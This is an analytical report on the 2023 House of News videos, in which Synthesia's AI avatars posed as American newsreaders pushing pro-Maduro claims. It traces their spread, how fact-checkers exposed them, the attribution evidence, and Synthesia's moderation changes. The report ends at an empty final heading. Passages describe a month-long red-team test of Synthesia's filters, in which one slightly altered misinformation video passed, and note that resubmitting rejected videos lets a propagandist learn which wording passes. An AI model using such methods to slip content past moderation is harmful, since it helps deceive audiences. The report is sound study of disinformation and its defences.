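# House of News: the AI-generated presenters in pro-Maduro videos, 2023

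## What were the House of News videos, and how did they reach Venezuelans?

House of News Español was a YouTube channel that released a handful of short videos in February 2023, in the style of an American news bulletin. Its presenters spoke English, with Spanish subtitles, and they praised Venezuela's economy and attacked the opposition to Nicolás Maduro, then the country's president. The presenters were avatars, computer-generated likenesses of real actors that speak whatever script a customer types. They came from the catalogue of Synthesia, a company in London. The clips spread on social media, and the state television channel, Venezolana de Televisión (VTV), broadcast some of them. It is harder to establish whether the government also ordered them.

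Maduro has been out of power since the United States seized him in January 2026. *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the fake images that followed. Delcy Rodríguez has since become acting president, according to Cazadores de Fake News' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy*.

### Venezuela in early 2023

The videos were mostly about the economy, which was still weak. Annual inflation was 350 per cent, according to local researchers cited in a March 2023 Financial Times article, which The Irish Times also carried. Basic foods and medicines were often scarce or too expensive to buy, and more than seven million people had left the country since 2015. Freedom House's *Venezuela*, part of the American organisation's yearly survey of internet freedom, records a monthly minimum wage of 130 bolívars, worth $5.26 by May 2023.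 But the government had relaxed its currency controls, and the economy had begun to grow again. Pro-government voices online exaggerated this modest recovery with the slogan "Venezuela is fixed", and the House of News videos exaggerated it in a similar way.

People in Venezuela had difficulty checking such claims. The newspaper El Nacional had stopped printing in 2018. More than a hundred web addresses were blocked, including independent news sites, according to the *No Rights on #InternetVE Report 2022–2023* by VE sin Filtro, a Venezuelan group that monitors censorship. In *Libertad en la Red*, Urribarrí lists the Venezuelan outlets Efecto Cocuyo, Armando.info and El Pitazo and the foreign outlets Infobae and NTN24 among those blocked. Both state and private internet providers blocked sites. In a December 2022 survey cited by Freedom House, 76 per cent of 1,275 respondents could not name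 a media outlet they trusted.

The government also had an established way of making its messages trend on Twitter. ProBox, an observatory that has tracked political trends on social media in Venezuela and three other countries since 2018, pieced together the daily routine, which El País described in *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023). Early each day, the communication ministry's Twitter account posted a hashtag, which a mixture of real users and automated accounts repeated until it trended. The real users received cash bonuses through Sistema Patria, the digital platform the state also uses to pay pensions and some salaries. Members of a Telegram group of 740 such tweeters put one week's bonus in February 2023 at between 96 and 120 bolívars, or $3 to $5. The monthly minimum wage was 130 bolívars.

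ProBox counted more than 10 million messages associated with Chavismo, the movement that takes its name from Maduro's predecessor Hugo Chávez, in a single week that month. It judged 96.5 per cent of them inauthentic. I̶t̶ 

also found 1.35 million messages under one hashtag about sanctions, from 15,392 users and another 5,750 suspected bots, which works out at about 64 messages an account. The 96.5 per cent is best read loosely. ProBox was judging patterns of behaviour, and a paid human who posts the same hashtag dozens of times a day looks a good deal like a piece of software.

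Volume of this kind can make a topic look popular, but it does little to make a claim look independent. An imitation foreign newscast offered that appearance of independence.

### Making a Synthesia video

A customer could make a video without using a camera or studio or hiring an actor. The customer took out a subscription and chose a stock avatar, which Synthesia had made from footage of a paid, consenting actor and offered to all its customers. The customer then typed a script and picked a language and a voice. The software turned the text into speech and generated a moving face whose lips followed the words. A finished video could be ready within 10 minutes, according to the Financial Times article.

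VICE put the price of the avatar service at $30 a month, PetaPixel's *Venezuelan Government is Using Deepfaked Presenters to Spread Disinformation* (2023) put it at less than $30, and El País at "just a few dollars". El País wrote of more than a hundred avatars, while the news agency AFP counted 93 in *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials*. On any of these figures, a convincing enough newsreader cost less than an hour of a real one's time, and customers had dozens to choose from. Some were dressed as television hosts, others wore a construction helmet or a chef's outfit, and one was Santa Claus.

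Most customers used Synthesia for things like staff training films, and its rules prohibited political content. The avatar was only part of a House of News video; somebody still had to write the script, find footage to cut in, and add a logo and title.

### What the videos contained

VICE found five videos on the channel, all less than a month old. The press described only some of them in any detail.

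The best-known video is titled "Venezuela and its economy, myth or reality?" Its blond presenter, Noah, sets out to discover whether the country is "really as destroyed as the media has claimed for years". As evidence that it isn't, he says hotels are full for Carnival, the February holiday, because Venezuelans are keen to spend their money on Caribbean beaches. The video lasts nearly two minutes, and about half of it shows a mobile phone while someone talks in Spanish about the prices of all-inclusive packages. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) quotes Noah asking, "Has the media exaggerated things in that place?" Even if the claim about hotels were true, it would be weak evidence, because it reflects only the people who can afford a hotel, and many can't in a country with a $5 minimum wage.

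A second presenter, Daren, covers the Caribbean Series, an international baseball tournament that Venezuela had just hosted, and the money it supposedly brought in.

Another video was about Juan Guaidó, who had led an interim government that claimed to be the legitimate alternative to Maduro's and had recently dissolved. VICE said the video covered how Guaidó had allegedly spent $150 million. The Financial Times gave the sum as $152 million and described the charge as mismanagement of funds by the interim government. It also named the presenter, "Emma", who concludes that Venezuelans "do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government". Only the Financial Times gave Emma's name. AFP mentioned just two presenters, Noah and Daren, though VICE noticed that the Guaidó video had a different avatar from Noah's.

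Less is known about the remaining videos. VICE mentioned one promoting a new baseball stadium, but it is unclear whether this was Daren's item. *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023), an investigation by the American intelligence firm Nisos, also mentions commentary on El Salvador's crackdown on organised crime. That is an odd subject for a channel devoted to good news about Venezuela, and perhaps a sign that whoever ran it wanted it to pass for a general news outlet.

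The videos' English was poor, with grammatical mistakes and talk of "paradisiacal" beaches, and Noah's speech was slightly out of sync with his lips. A native speaker would probably have noticed within seconds, but it isn't clear that native speakers were the intended audience. The titles, subtitles and channel description were in Spanish. Adrián González, who directs the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News ("Fake News Hunters"), told VICE that the videos "are created for the Venezuelan public", who would not notice the broken English. María Virginia Marín, the head of ProBox, thought they were partly aimed at an international audience. The use of Spanish supports González's view, as does the way the videos spread.

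### From YouTube to state television

Someone paid to promote the videos. On 5 February 2023 the fact-checkers Cazadores de Fake News warned on Twitter, in a post quoted by Freedom House, that the person in one of the videos did not exist and that someone was paying to run it as an advertisement on YouTube. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* also describes the Noah and Daren videos as YouTube advertisements. El País seems to place the advertising on TikTok, but its sentence is loosely worded and mentions both platforms. The evidence for YouTube is stronger because the fact-checkers reported the advertisement while it was running, though there may have been advertising on TikTok as well.

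The view counts come from different days and cover different things:

| What was counted | Views on YouTube | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video, title not given | 110,000 | 5 February 2023 | Cazadores de Fake News, in Freedom House |
| Noah on tourism | 270,000 | Undated, while the channel was still up | VICE |
| The Guaidó item | More than 100,000 | Undated, while the channel was still up | VICE |
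| The videos together | Nearly 716,000 | 3 March 2023 | Misbar |

The last figure comes from *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023), an article by the fact-checking site Misbar, which does not explain where it got the number. The figure is possible. VICE's two counts add up to at least 370,000, which would leave about 346,000 for the other videos, including the baseball item. But the evidence safely supports only "hundreds of thousands", the phrase El País used. A view also doesn't mean that someone looked for the video, because advertising shows clips to people who are waiting to watch something else.

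The clips spread from YouTube to Twitter and TikTok, where, VICE reported, minor pro-government personalities presented them as favourable coverage of Venezuela by the foreign press. This made the clips more convincing, because people who came across one in a tweet saw an American-sounding newsreader and a Venezuelan commentator vouching for him. They didn't see the YouTube channel page, which showed that House of News had only five videos and no history.

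In the baseball item, Daren reports that fans spent $10 million on tickets and $7 million on food. AFP found that no official figures existed, so nobody could confirm or disprove the numbers. Even if accurate, they would not show a profit, because they cover only revenue and the government had not disclosed what it spent on the two stadiums it built for the tournament in record time.

Nisos found the same wording and sales statistics in a video that a Venezuelan marketing specialist had posted under his own name several days before the House of News video. It argued that he probably ran House of News too. His video gave no source for the figures, which House of News then presented through what appeared to be an American journalist. Barry Cartaya, one of VTV's best-known presenters, later played the House of News clip on the channel and claimed that people were talking about the numbers "in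 the United States and a large part of Latin America".

VTV's hosts played such clips straight from tweets. González thought they did this to reach a national audience with the material while avoiding responsibility for it, because it came from social networks. A presenter who announces that the tournament earned $17 million can be asked to support the claim. If he shows a tweet of a foreign newscast instead, he is only reporting that other people are making the claim, and if the newscast turns out to be fake, he can say he was deceived too.

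The disclaimer was explicit at least once. *Incident 487* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces a Cazadores de Fake News tweet about the baseball item. The tweet quotes the words "No lo dice Venezolana de Televisión, no lo dice este servidor", roughly "It isn't Venezolana de Televisión saying this, and it isn't yours truly". The tweet as reproduced there does not name the speaker, but the words are plainly a television host's, and Cartaya is the host AFP linked to that clip.

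Television also made the videos available to Venezuelans without a usable internet connection. In 2022, according to figures cited by Freedom House, fixed-line internet penetration was 9 per cent and mobile broadband penetration was 49 per cent. Most people could not afford even a basic mobile data package. VTV is free to air and, as Urribarrí points out, covers practically the whole country. Nobody seems to have published an audience figure for the broadcasts, but viewers without a usable connection saw the clip introduced by a familiar presenter and had no easy way to look up the House of News.

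## How were the videos exposed, and who was behind them?

Cazadores de Fake News exposed the presenters in early February 2023, before the press took an interest in them. According to the group's *Manual Cazadores* (2023), it began in 2019, when some Venezuelan friends living through long power cuts started sharing reliable news on WhatsApp and then checking the rumours that reached them there. Its members work from public material, mostly with tools that anyone can use.

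### Identifying the avatars

The fact-checkers started with an unnamed presenter in a YouTube advertisement. They used PimEyes, a search engine that looks for other pictures of the same face, because an ordinary reverse image search finds copies of a picture and is little help with a frame from a new video. PimEyes returned near-identical pictures, and the fact-checkers matched the man to an avatar in Synthesia's catalogue.

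The match between the two faces is the most solid finding in the case, because anyone could compare them. It doesn't show who wrote the script, though. Synthesia's chief executive told VICE that the company had tens of thousands of customers, and any of them could have picked the same presenter.

The group's 5 February warning was about the advertisement. It posted again after VTV played the baseball item. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Video Featured Fictitious News Anchors Discussing Venezuela's Economy* dates that episode to 15 February. If that date is right, VTV probably aired the item after the first warning, since Daren gives takings for a tournament that had only just finished. That makes it a little harder to believe that the broadcaster was simply fooled, although quite possibly nobody there had seen the warning.

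### The press coverage

El País had published its article by 21 February, when Semafor summarised it. VICE followed in late February or early March. The Washington Post had published by 3 March, when PetaPixel and Misbar both drew on its reporting. AFP's report and the Financial Times' *Deepfake ‘news’ videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) appeared in mid-March.

Most of this coverage is not independent confirmation. Semafor, PetaPixel and Misbar mainly retold other outlets' stories, and El País, VICE and the Financial Times all relied on Cazadores de Fake News for their account of the operation. The coverage confirms that the presenters were avatars and that VTV broadcast them. The outlets mostly repeated the same few people's opinions about who made the videos, and sometimes stated them more firmly than those people had.

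El País made the strongest claim, reporting that the fact-checkers had warned of "a new state-sponsored disinformation campaign by Chavismo". Its quote from Héctor Mazarri, a journalist in the group, was weaker. He described "an organized attempt to push certain narratives favorable to the government". Someone could organise such a campaign without government money, and Mazarri's quoted remarks don't mention who paid for it.

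González, the group's director, told VICE, "I cannot directly attribute these videos to the government of Nicolás Maduro." His theory was that they belonged to an organised strategy, and he explained the lack of a link to the government by saying that people design covert operations not to leave one. He may well be right. But his explanation would fit any anonymous pro-government channel, including one the government had nothing to do with, so the lack of a link isn't evidence for his theory.

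PetaPixel opened its article by saying that Venezuela's government was using the fake presenters. This is true in the sense that a state broadcaster aired the videos, but many readers probably took it to mean that the government made them. The AI Incident Database was more careful and listed the party that deployed Synthesia's software as "Unknown".

### Maduro's reply and the government's denial

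In February, Maduro mocked the accusation more than he answered it. AFP reported that he said, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," and then "I am a robot," while trying to imitate one. The first remark may have meant that ordinary supporters had made the videos.

The government also denied any relationship between House of News and VTV, according to Nisos, which names no official and gives no date. Taken literally, this is narrower than a denial that the government had commissioned the videos, because a ministry or a party office could have ordered them without involving the broadcaster. But the wording comes from a second-hand summary, so it is weak evidence of what the government meant. The government would probably have denied the connection whether or not there was one.

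### The case for government involvement

The videos followed the government's line. Misbar pointed out that the item on tourism echoed Maduro's recent claim that tourism was the "secret weapon" of Venezuela's economic rebirth. But Maduro had made the claim in public, so any supporter, or any marketing firm hoping for government work, could have repeated it.

The VTV broadcasts are weak evidence that the government ordered the House of News videos. In *Exposed*, González (2023) examined six anonymous Instagram accounts that posed as news outlets and that his group calls "The Disinformation Factory". *Con el Mazo Dando*, the VTV programme hosted by the Chavista politician Diosdado Cabello, showed material from these accounts at least six times. González could not establish who ran the accounts either. VTV was evidently willing to broadcast useful material of obscure origin, so it would probably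 have aired House of News whether or not the government had ordered the videos.

Cazadores de Fake News' manual says such a broadcast "launders" the origin of a claim. An operation plants a story in a fake outlet, a real journalist or broadcaster repeats it, and the people behind the operation then cite the real outlet without mentioning the fake one. The manual adds that the real outlet may not know what it is repeating. VTV, however, named the fake outlet, which fits the idea that it wanted a foreign source to cite but doesn't settle whether its staff knew the source was fake.

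González also places House of News in a group of six YouTube propaganda channels whose administrators paid to advertise some of their videos. He says a study published in August 2022 had already connected the group to the Instagram accounts and to a team of paid tweeters. This would make House of News the latest product of an established operation, and it is probably the most important claim anyone has made about the channel's origins, short of naming an operator. But the study can't have examined the House of News videos, which appeared in February 2023. Somebody must have connected the channel to the group later, and González doesn't explain how. Even if the connection holds, the group's administrators are also anonymous.

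In 2017 the Venezuelan branch of the Press and Society Institute, a free-speech organisation, published a leaked presentation bearing the interior ministry's logo. It set out a plan to train a "troll army", with squads for different tasks, including one for fake news. Misbar, citing the institute, reported that the government had approved the plan, but González writes that nobody ever verified that it was carried out. The document makes it easier to believe that officials would want something like House of News, but it is six years older than the channel and describes no particular outlet.

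The same fact-checkers do attribute the paid hashtag network known as "Tuiteros de la Patria" to the government. The communication ministry's instructions were public, and the money came through a state system, at least until June 2023. Nobody has produced evidence of such instructions or payments for House of News.

Synthesia's prices were low enough that a single enthusiast could have made the videos without a state's resources. The advertising is a better reason to suspect an organised sponsor, because somebody paid to promote the videos, but no published figure shows how much they spent.

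### The Nisos investigation

Eduardo Mosqueira, a professor at the University of A Coruña, told AFP that a fake video is fairly easy to recognise but much harder to trace. He imagined that tracing it would be impossible if its makers had been even slightly careful. In May 2023 Nisos published findings that suggested they had not been careful, and judged that a Venezuelan marketing specialist had "likely" operated the channel.

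The best of its evidence is the matching baseball script. The man's own video also used similar footage. Coincidence is very unlikely, because there were no official figures that two people could have copied independently. He posted his video several days before Daren's, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that he copied the House of News video.

Whoever ran House of News could also have copied the script from the man's video, which was public. Or both could have worked from a text that a third person had circulated, which is plausible given the government's use of paid tweeters. In that case, the man would be one of several people paid to spread a message, and the operator could be someone else. A second matching script, or a draft that was never public, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Nisos describes only the one match.

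The other clues add less:

- **Location.** The transparency information on House of News's social media page placed its operator in Venezuela, where the man also says he lives. This counts against the idea of a foreign newsroom, but it fits a very large number of Venezuelans, and it would fit a government office too.
- **Interest in AI.** In February 2023 he published a video about using AI to create characters for a series. He evidently knew about such tools and liked them. So did many people who worked in marketing that winter, and Synthesia required little skill.
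- **Logos.** Nisos compared the channel's logo with one he had reportedly made for a client. Both used empty space to form shapes, mixed thin and thick strokes, and worked an object into the lettering. These are common devices in logo design, and an investigator who already has a suspect will tend to find resemblances of this kind.

Together, these clues make him a reasonable suspect, but the case depends mostly on the script. If the script has another explanation, the other evidence shows only that he is a Venezuelan who works in marketing, uses AI and designs logos in a familiar style.

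Nisos then tried to connect him to the state through his listed employer, which had taken part in at least three contracts with a state-linked mining company as of 2019. The United States had sanctioned one of the mining company's subsidiaries over illicit gold mining, but that has no bearing on who made the videos. The contracts show that the employer had done business with the state about four years before the videos. Nisos doesn't say what the work was, or that the man had any part in it.

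He and the head of another communications company also followed each other on social media. That executive had once been director of social media at the communication ministry, and his company had employed a different marketing specialist whom Nisos considered the likely operator of a fake Twitter persona. The persona had promoted Gustavo Petro before Colombia's 2022 presidential election, along with other Latin American politicians friendly to Caracas. But people in the same trade in the same country often follow one another, and a mutual follow doesn't show that they worked together. Nisos suggested a closer link between the two companies because their social media names had resembled each other, partly through the letters "VE", but these are just the abbreviation for Venezuela.

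These business connections would suggest a possible client if Nisos had shown that the man ran the channel, but they are weak evidence that he did. The link between House of News and the ministry therefore depends on several uncertain steps, and is less certain than any one of them.

Nisos acknowledged much of this. It wrote that its researchers "did not directly tie" the channel to the government, and added a disclaimer that its findings were assessments of probability and not necessarily fact. The report's title, however, places a marketing specialist "behind" the journalists without the word "likely". The report includes no response from the man, who is a private person.

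Proving who made the videos might not reveal who commissioned them. Cazadores de Fake News describe an earlier case in which a digital marketing company helped create at least 22 fake news sites as part of a campaign in favour of Alex Saab, a businessman whom Cape Verde had extradited to the United States. The company took the sites down the same day the fact-checkers published their findings. It said it had only been an intermediary and denied any connection with the wider campaign. If a marketing specialist made the House of News videos, they could give a similar answer, and it might be true.

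### YouTube's removal of the channel

YouTube removed House of News after Synthesia reported its content, according to AFP. Reports differ slightly on the date. PetaPixel had found the channel "terminated" by 3 March, but the Financial Times wrote in mid-March that YouTube had suspended five accounts, including House of News, "last week". YouTube may have removed the accounts in stages, or the newspaper may have used "last week" loosely. González writes that YouTube had suspended all six channels in his group by the end of March.

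Google, which owns YouTube, also reported removals that month in its *TAG Bulletin* (2023), a quarterly list of the influence operations it had shut down. The company said it had terminated 10 YouTube channels and 4 advertising accounts in an investigation into "coordinated influence operations linked to Venezuela". The channels had posted content in Spanish that supported Maduro.

Google did not name the channels, so its bulletin entry could be about House of News but could just as well be about other channels. The month, the politics and the advertising accounts all fit House of News, and the counts of five, six and ten could describe overlapping parts of one group. But Google described the content as Spanish, while the House of News presenters spoke English, and elsewhere in the same bulletin it listed both languages when a campaign had used two. Google may have ignored one English-speaking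 channel among ten, or classified the videos by their subtitles.

Even if House of News was among the ten, "linked to Venezuela" would not mean that Google had traced it to the government. The bulletin gave only the country for Venezuela, whereas for several Russian campaigns Google named the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts, or mentioned a consulting firm or ties to Russian intelligence.

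Synthesia and Google probably know more than they have published. Synthesia told VICE that it had identified the customer when it banned the account, and Google would normally have billing details for anyone who advertised on YouTube. Neither Synthesia's statements to the press nor Google's bulletin named anyone behind House of News. The companies' records could show whether the man Nisos suspected was responsible, and might show whether someone else had paid. Outside investigators can sometimes find leads without such records. In 2026, Cazadores de Fake News found traces of an Argentine firm behind a much larger network of fake newscasts.

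## Why did Synthesia's rules not stop the videos, and what did the company change?

The House of News videos broke the rules Synthesia had in February 2023. The company said on its website that "political, sexual, personal, criminal and discriminatory content is not tolerated or approved", as quoted in *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, a report by Graphika, an American firm that studies influence operations. Synthesia also promised "an explicit internal screening process" for everything customers made. The ban on political content plainly covered a video about how Juan Guaidó's interim government spent its money, so the failure was in the screening.

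### Four moderators and a hard judgement

Four people monitored violations of Synthesia's terms, according to *News You Can Misuse*, an article summarising the New York Times' reporting. The company told the Financial Times that it produced about 10,000 videos a month. To check every video, each of the four would have had to watch about 120 every working day, or one every four minutes.

Synthesia presumably left most of the moderation to software. Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs and policy, says the company has always checked every script before generating the video. In *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, Voica (2026) calls this moderation at the point of creation. If he is right, the House of News scripts passed this check more than once. Synthesia hasn't said publicly whether software or a person let them through.

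Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, gave the company's best explanation in early February 2023, when VICE asked him about a different set of propaganda videos. He said the scripts "do not use explicit language" and that judging them required "deep contextual understanding of the subject matter". Semafor reported that when he was shown a clip from another operation, he said, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation."

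Noah's claim that hotels were full for Carnival would have been hard for a moderator to flag. It contains no threat or obscenity, and a hotel chain could put nearly the same sentence in an advertisement. To see the problem, a moderator in London would have needed to know something about Venezuelan wages and to guess that the customer would pass the video off as foreign journalism. There were no official figures to check the baseball takings against, so a moderator could not have verified them in four minutes.

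Riparbelli's explanation of why the company missed misinformation accounts well for the tourism video but poorly for the Guaidó video, because the rules also prohibited politics, which is much easier to recognise. A moderator could tell that a script about the interim government's use of $150 million was political without knowing what happened to the money. A simple search for Guaidó's name would have found it.

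### Wolf News and Burkina Faso

Synthesia had already had trouble with two other operations. In late 2022 Graphika saw Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network it had been exposing since 2019, promote two videos from an invented outlet called Wolf News. One accused the American government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Graphika's researchers at first took the newsreaders for paid actors, but reverse image searches found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the man introduces himself as "Mr. Cruise" and says he is an avatar. Synthesia's website listed the pair as "Anna" and "Jason".

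Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. The clips failed as propaganda, with no more than 300 views each. Synthesia suspended the account after someone alerted the company to the videos, according to *News You Can Misuse*.

The other operation supported the military government of Burkina Faso, whose leader, Ibrahim Traoré, had seized power in a coup in September 2022. In January 2023, clips of American-sounding avatars urging people to back the new authorities spread on WhatsApp. One avatar called herself Alisha and said she was a Pan-Africanist, a word she mispronounced. On 23 January, a supporter of the government posted a second clip on Facebook, with different avatars reading the same script. He told VICE World News that he hadn't known the clip was AI-generated (*Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup*, 2023).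 Synthesia banned the customer but would not say who it was.

The same report describes a promotional video on Synthesia's YouTube account in which one of the avatars from the Burkina Faso clips says the company's moderators make it "impossible to spread misinformation, disinformation or obscenity" with its product.

The Financial Times article places these videos in Mali, almost certainly by mistake. Graphika, Semafor and VICE all say Burkina Faso, and Alisha addresses "the Burkinabe people", meaning the people of Burkina Faso.

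The two cases gave Synthesia perhaps two weeks' warning, which is not long to rebuild a moderation system. Graphika spotted Wolf News in 2022, but it can't have published its report before late January, because the report mentions the Burkina Faso clips. By 5 February somebody was already advertising a House of News video on YouTube. The baseball item is harder to excuse, because it came out after the tournament, when Riparbelli had already promised improvements.

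### The ban

When VICE asked Synthesia about the Venezuelan videos, the company did not confirm whether they broke its rules. Shortly after VICE published its article, a spokesperson said Synthesia had identified and banned the user for breaching its terms and was conducting "an urgent review" of its moderation. In mid-March the company gave the Financial Times a more flattering account, saying it had banned the client as soon as an employee discovered the video on Twitter.

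Neither statement gives a date for the ban, so both could be true. The employee may have seen the video before VICE contacted the company. If so, Synthesia had already banned the customer when it declined to tell VICE whether the videos broke its rules. A press officer might not have known of the ban, but that would be odd, since the company had readily announced the Burkina Faso ban.

Alternatively, the employee saw the video after VICE's enquiry, perhaps because people on Twitter were discussing the article. In that case, "as soon as" is true only of that employee, because VICE had already asked about the videos and Semafor had named Synthesia in connection with them on 21 February. This version seems more likely, though the evidence is weak. Either way, the company learned of the videos from outside its own screening, as it had with Wolf News.

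### The rules on news and politics since March 2023

Synthesia told the Financial Times that it had banned all content in the style of a news report, added a digital watermark to identify videos as AI-generated, and made its review of each video stricter. It said its moderators could also now see whether the company had rejected a customer's earlier requests. This implies that moderators had previously judged scripts without knowing the customer's record.

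The ban on news was the best of the four changes because it avoided Riparbelli's problem. A moderator can see at once that a script reads like a news bulletin, without having to check hard-to-verify claims such as what baseball fans spent on food.

By July 2024 Synthesia had relaxed its ban and allowed news content from news organisations with enterprise subscriptions, GZERO Media (2024) reported. In August the company said that other organisations could not use stock avatars for media reporting, and that nobody could use them for political opinion. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) attributes the company's updated policies on news and politics to Graphika's findings, but doesn't mention Venezuela.

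A stricter rule on politics followed on 10 October 2024. *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024) announced that political content now required both an enterprise account, for which the company verifies the customer's identity, and a custom avatar, modelled on a real person with that person's consent. Under this rule, whoever ran House of News would have had to identify themselves to Synthesia and find somebody willing to have the presenter modelled on them, a serious obstacle for an anonymous operation.

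By January 2026, Synthesia was applying the same two conditions to news. *Disagreeable Content*, a help-centre page by Diaz-Gomes, still allows stock avatars for a few harmless uses in these fields, such as announcing new hires inside a company or recounting historical political events.

Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force in November 2026, is slightly looser, because it permits stock avatars in news broadcasts, political campaigns and commentary on current events with the company's written consent. ConductAtlas' archive record of the document, *Synthesia Acceptable Use Policy*, shows that in October 2026 it was still dated February 2024. The current text must be newer than that, because it cites the European Union's AI Act by a number that the law received only later in 2024.

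The policy also requires written consent before a customer uses a stock avatar in paid social media advertising, which is how House of News found much of its audience. This rule is difficult to enforce when a video is made, because the script doesn't show whether the customer will later pay YouTube to promote it. Synthesia would probably have to wait for someone to notice the advertisement.

Two other weaknesses remain, the first of which concerns custom avatars. In 2024 these were likenesses of real people, so Voica could present them as a guarantee of accountability. In *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, Voica (2026) extends the category to AI-generated faces that customers design, and says custom avatars have more relaxed rules than stock ones. If customers could use an invented face for political content, much of the 2024 safeguard would be gone. The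 help page suggests they can't, because it limits such content to "Studio" and "Personal" avatars, the two kinds that Synthesia makes from real people.

The second weakness is that moderators have to decide what a video is about. Diaz-Gomes lets enterprise customers use stock avatars to promote holiday activities and accommodation, and much of Noah's video was about these. A more careful propagandist could drop the newsroom and the complaint about the media, keep the full hotels and happy holidaymakers, and submit the script as travel promotion. They would still need an enterprise account, and the video would be less useful to state television because it would no longer look like foreign news.

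Synthesia now forbids customers to remove the watermark or any other mechanism for showing that a video is AI-generated. The policy doesn't say whether viewers can see the watermark. An invisible one could help a fact-checker with the right software, but it would not have helped someone watching Noah on VTV.

### Stricter review

Synthesia had assigned 10 per cent of its staff to trust and safety work by August 2024. That summer it also completed its first test of its moderation with an outside partner. Two investigators from Risky Business Solutions spent a month trying to make videos that broke the rules. One was a former analyst at the American National Security Agency, and the other had a background in air force influence operations. Synthesia reported that its systems stopped every attempt to make polarising, news-like political content or to promote dubious cryptocurrencies.

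One video got through, a slightly altered piece of misinformation about COVID-19. The software had correctly flagged it, but a human moderator approved it by mistake. The investigators then tested the same area further and got nothing else past the system. The company also refused an accurate video on current affairs, as one would expect under a rule that restricts types of video regardless of accuracy.

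The result is encouraging, since House of News can fairly be described as polarising, news-like content. But the evidence is the company's own account of a test it took part in, and the company does not say how many attempts "every" covers.

Synthesia reports that its software reviewed 11.58 million items in 2025, up from 6.56 million in 2024, and removed 841,957 of them, up from 314,403. The share removed rose from about 4.8 to 7.3 per cent. The number of items reaching human reviewers fell from 792,586 to 441,086, although Voica also gives a figure of 382,792 for manual review in 2025 and doesn't explain the difference.

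These numbers show that the system is busy, but not how much propaganda gets past it, because nobody can count the videos that go unnoticed. A rise in removals could mean more abuse, better software or more mistakes. Synthesia certainly made some mistakes. Customers appealed 12,450 decisions in 2025, and the company reversed about 31 per cent of them.

A comparison by the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF is more useful because Synthesia didn't run it. In 2026 RTBF tried to make scams, political propaganda and other harmful videos with several AI video tools. According to Voica, Synthesia blocked the attempts, while several competitors generated everything RTBF asked for. If that is right, Synthesia has become a poor choice for anyone planning another House of News, but they could still use one of those competitors.

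In June 2026 Synthesia announced a partnership with Cinder, which supplies moderation software. An AI agent now reviews each decision the software makes and passes a case to a human only when it needs real judgement. In 2023 Riparbelli had argued that judging scripts like these required a deep understanding of their context. Software can interpret context far better now than it could then, so giving it more of the work may well be an improvement.

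The company has also become more lenient towards customers who fail a check. Until recently they could lose the whole video, including earlier versions. Since the changes Voica announced in April 2026, they can edit a rejected video and submit it again. Voica also wants the system to stop fewer harmless videos. This leniency is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly make training films, but allowing resubmission also lets a patient propagandist learn which wording passes. The one failure in the 2024 test involved slight changes to a video of this kind.

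The record of past rejections, the last of the March 2023 changes, therefore matters more now. Under its *Content Moderation* rules, Synthesia directly blocks content from repeat offenders it has already banned. It closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025.

### Dan Dewhirst and the actors' consent

One of the presenters in the Venezuelan videos had the face of Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had appeared in Ridley Scott's *Prometheus*. He took the job during the pandemic, when acting work was scarce and he had bills to pay. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face* dates his contract to 2021, while International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* dates it to 2022. Both articles draw on interviews he gave to other outlets. The earlier year is more likely, because Far Out also reports that two years passed before someone sent him the video, which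 appeared in February 2023.

Dewhirst had worried about the contract at the time and contacted his agent, his union and lawyers. He wondered what a company would want an avatar to say that it couldn't get a real person to say. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes, according to Far Out. The company may have meant it, but it could keep that promise only if its moderation worked.

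He described his reaction to the video as dread and shame, and told Deadline, "I'm literally the face of fake news." He also worried about his career. "I may have lost clients," he told The Guardian, in an interview that Futurism quotes. Such losses are hard to confirm because actors rarely find out why they weren't hired. In interviews he said that Maduro himself had used the video, but the evidence on who made it doesn't go that far.

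Synthesia has since published more about its arrangements with actors. Actors license their likeness for three years for a flat fee and can withdraw at any time, after which the company deletes the avatar. Withdrawal prevents new videos but doesn't remove clips that have already been on television. *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025) also announced a pool of company shares worth $1 million for selected actors whose avatars had been popular with customers or had featured in the company's marketing. The shares don't compensate actors for misuse.

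Synthesia's current policy forbids customers to make viewers think that the actor behind a stock avatar personally holds the opinions in the script, but it exempts enterprise customers. For a custom avatar, the customer needs the consent of the person depicted. Stock actors therefore have less protection on this point than people who had avatars made of themselves, although the separate restrictions on news and politics would cover a case like Dewhirst's.

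Before the videos appeared, the British performers' union Equity had called on the government in *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022) to reform performers' rights and introduce image rights, which would give people legal control over the use of their likeness. Its conference later backed a "regime of personality rights" covering voice and image, Morning Star reported in *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. The union has also planned mass requests for the data that technology and entertainment companies hold on its members, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*.

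Most of this would help performers whose likeness a company has used without permission. Dewhirst had given permission, and his complaint was about what strangers could then make his likeness say. An image right might not have helped him much once he had signed it over, but he could have enforced a contract that ruled out political use. Equity has also sought protection through contracts. Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* reported that in December 2025 the union asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to get AI protections into union agreements.

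## Did the videos persuade anyone, and what followed in Venezuela?

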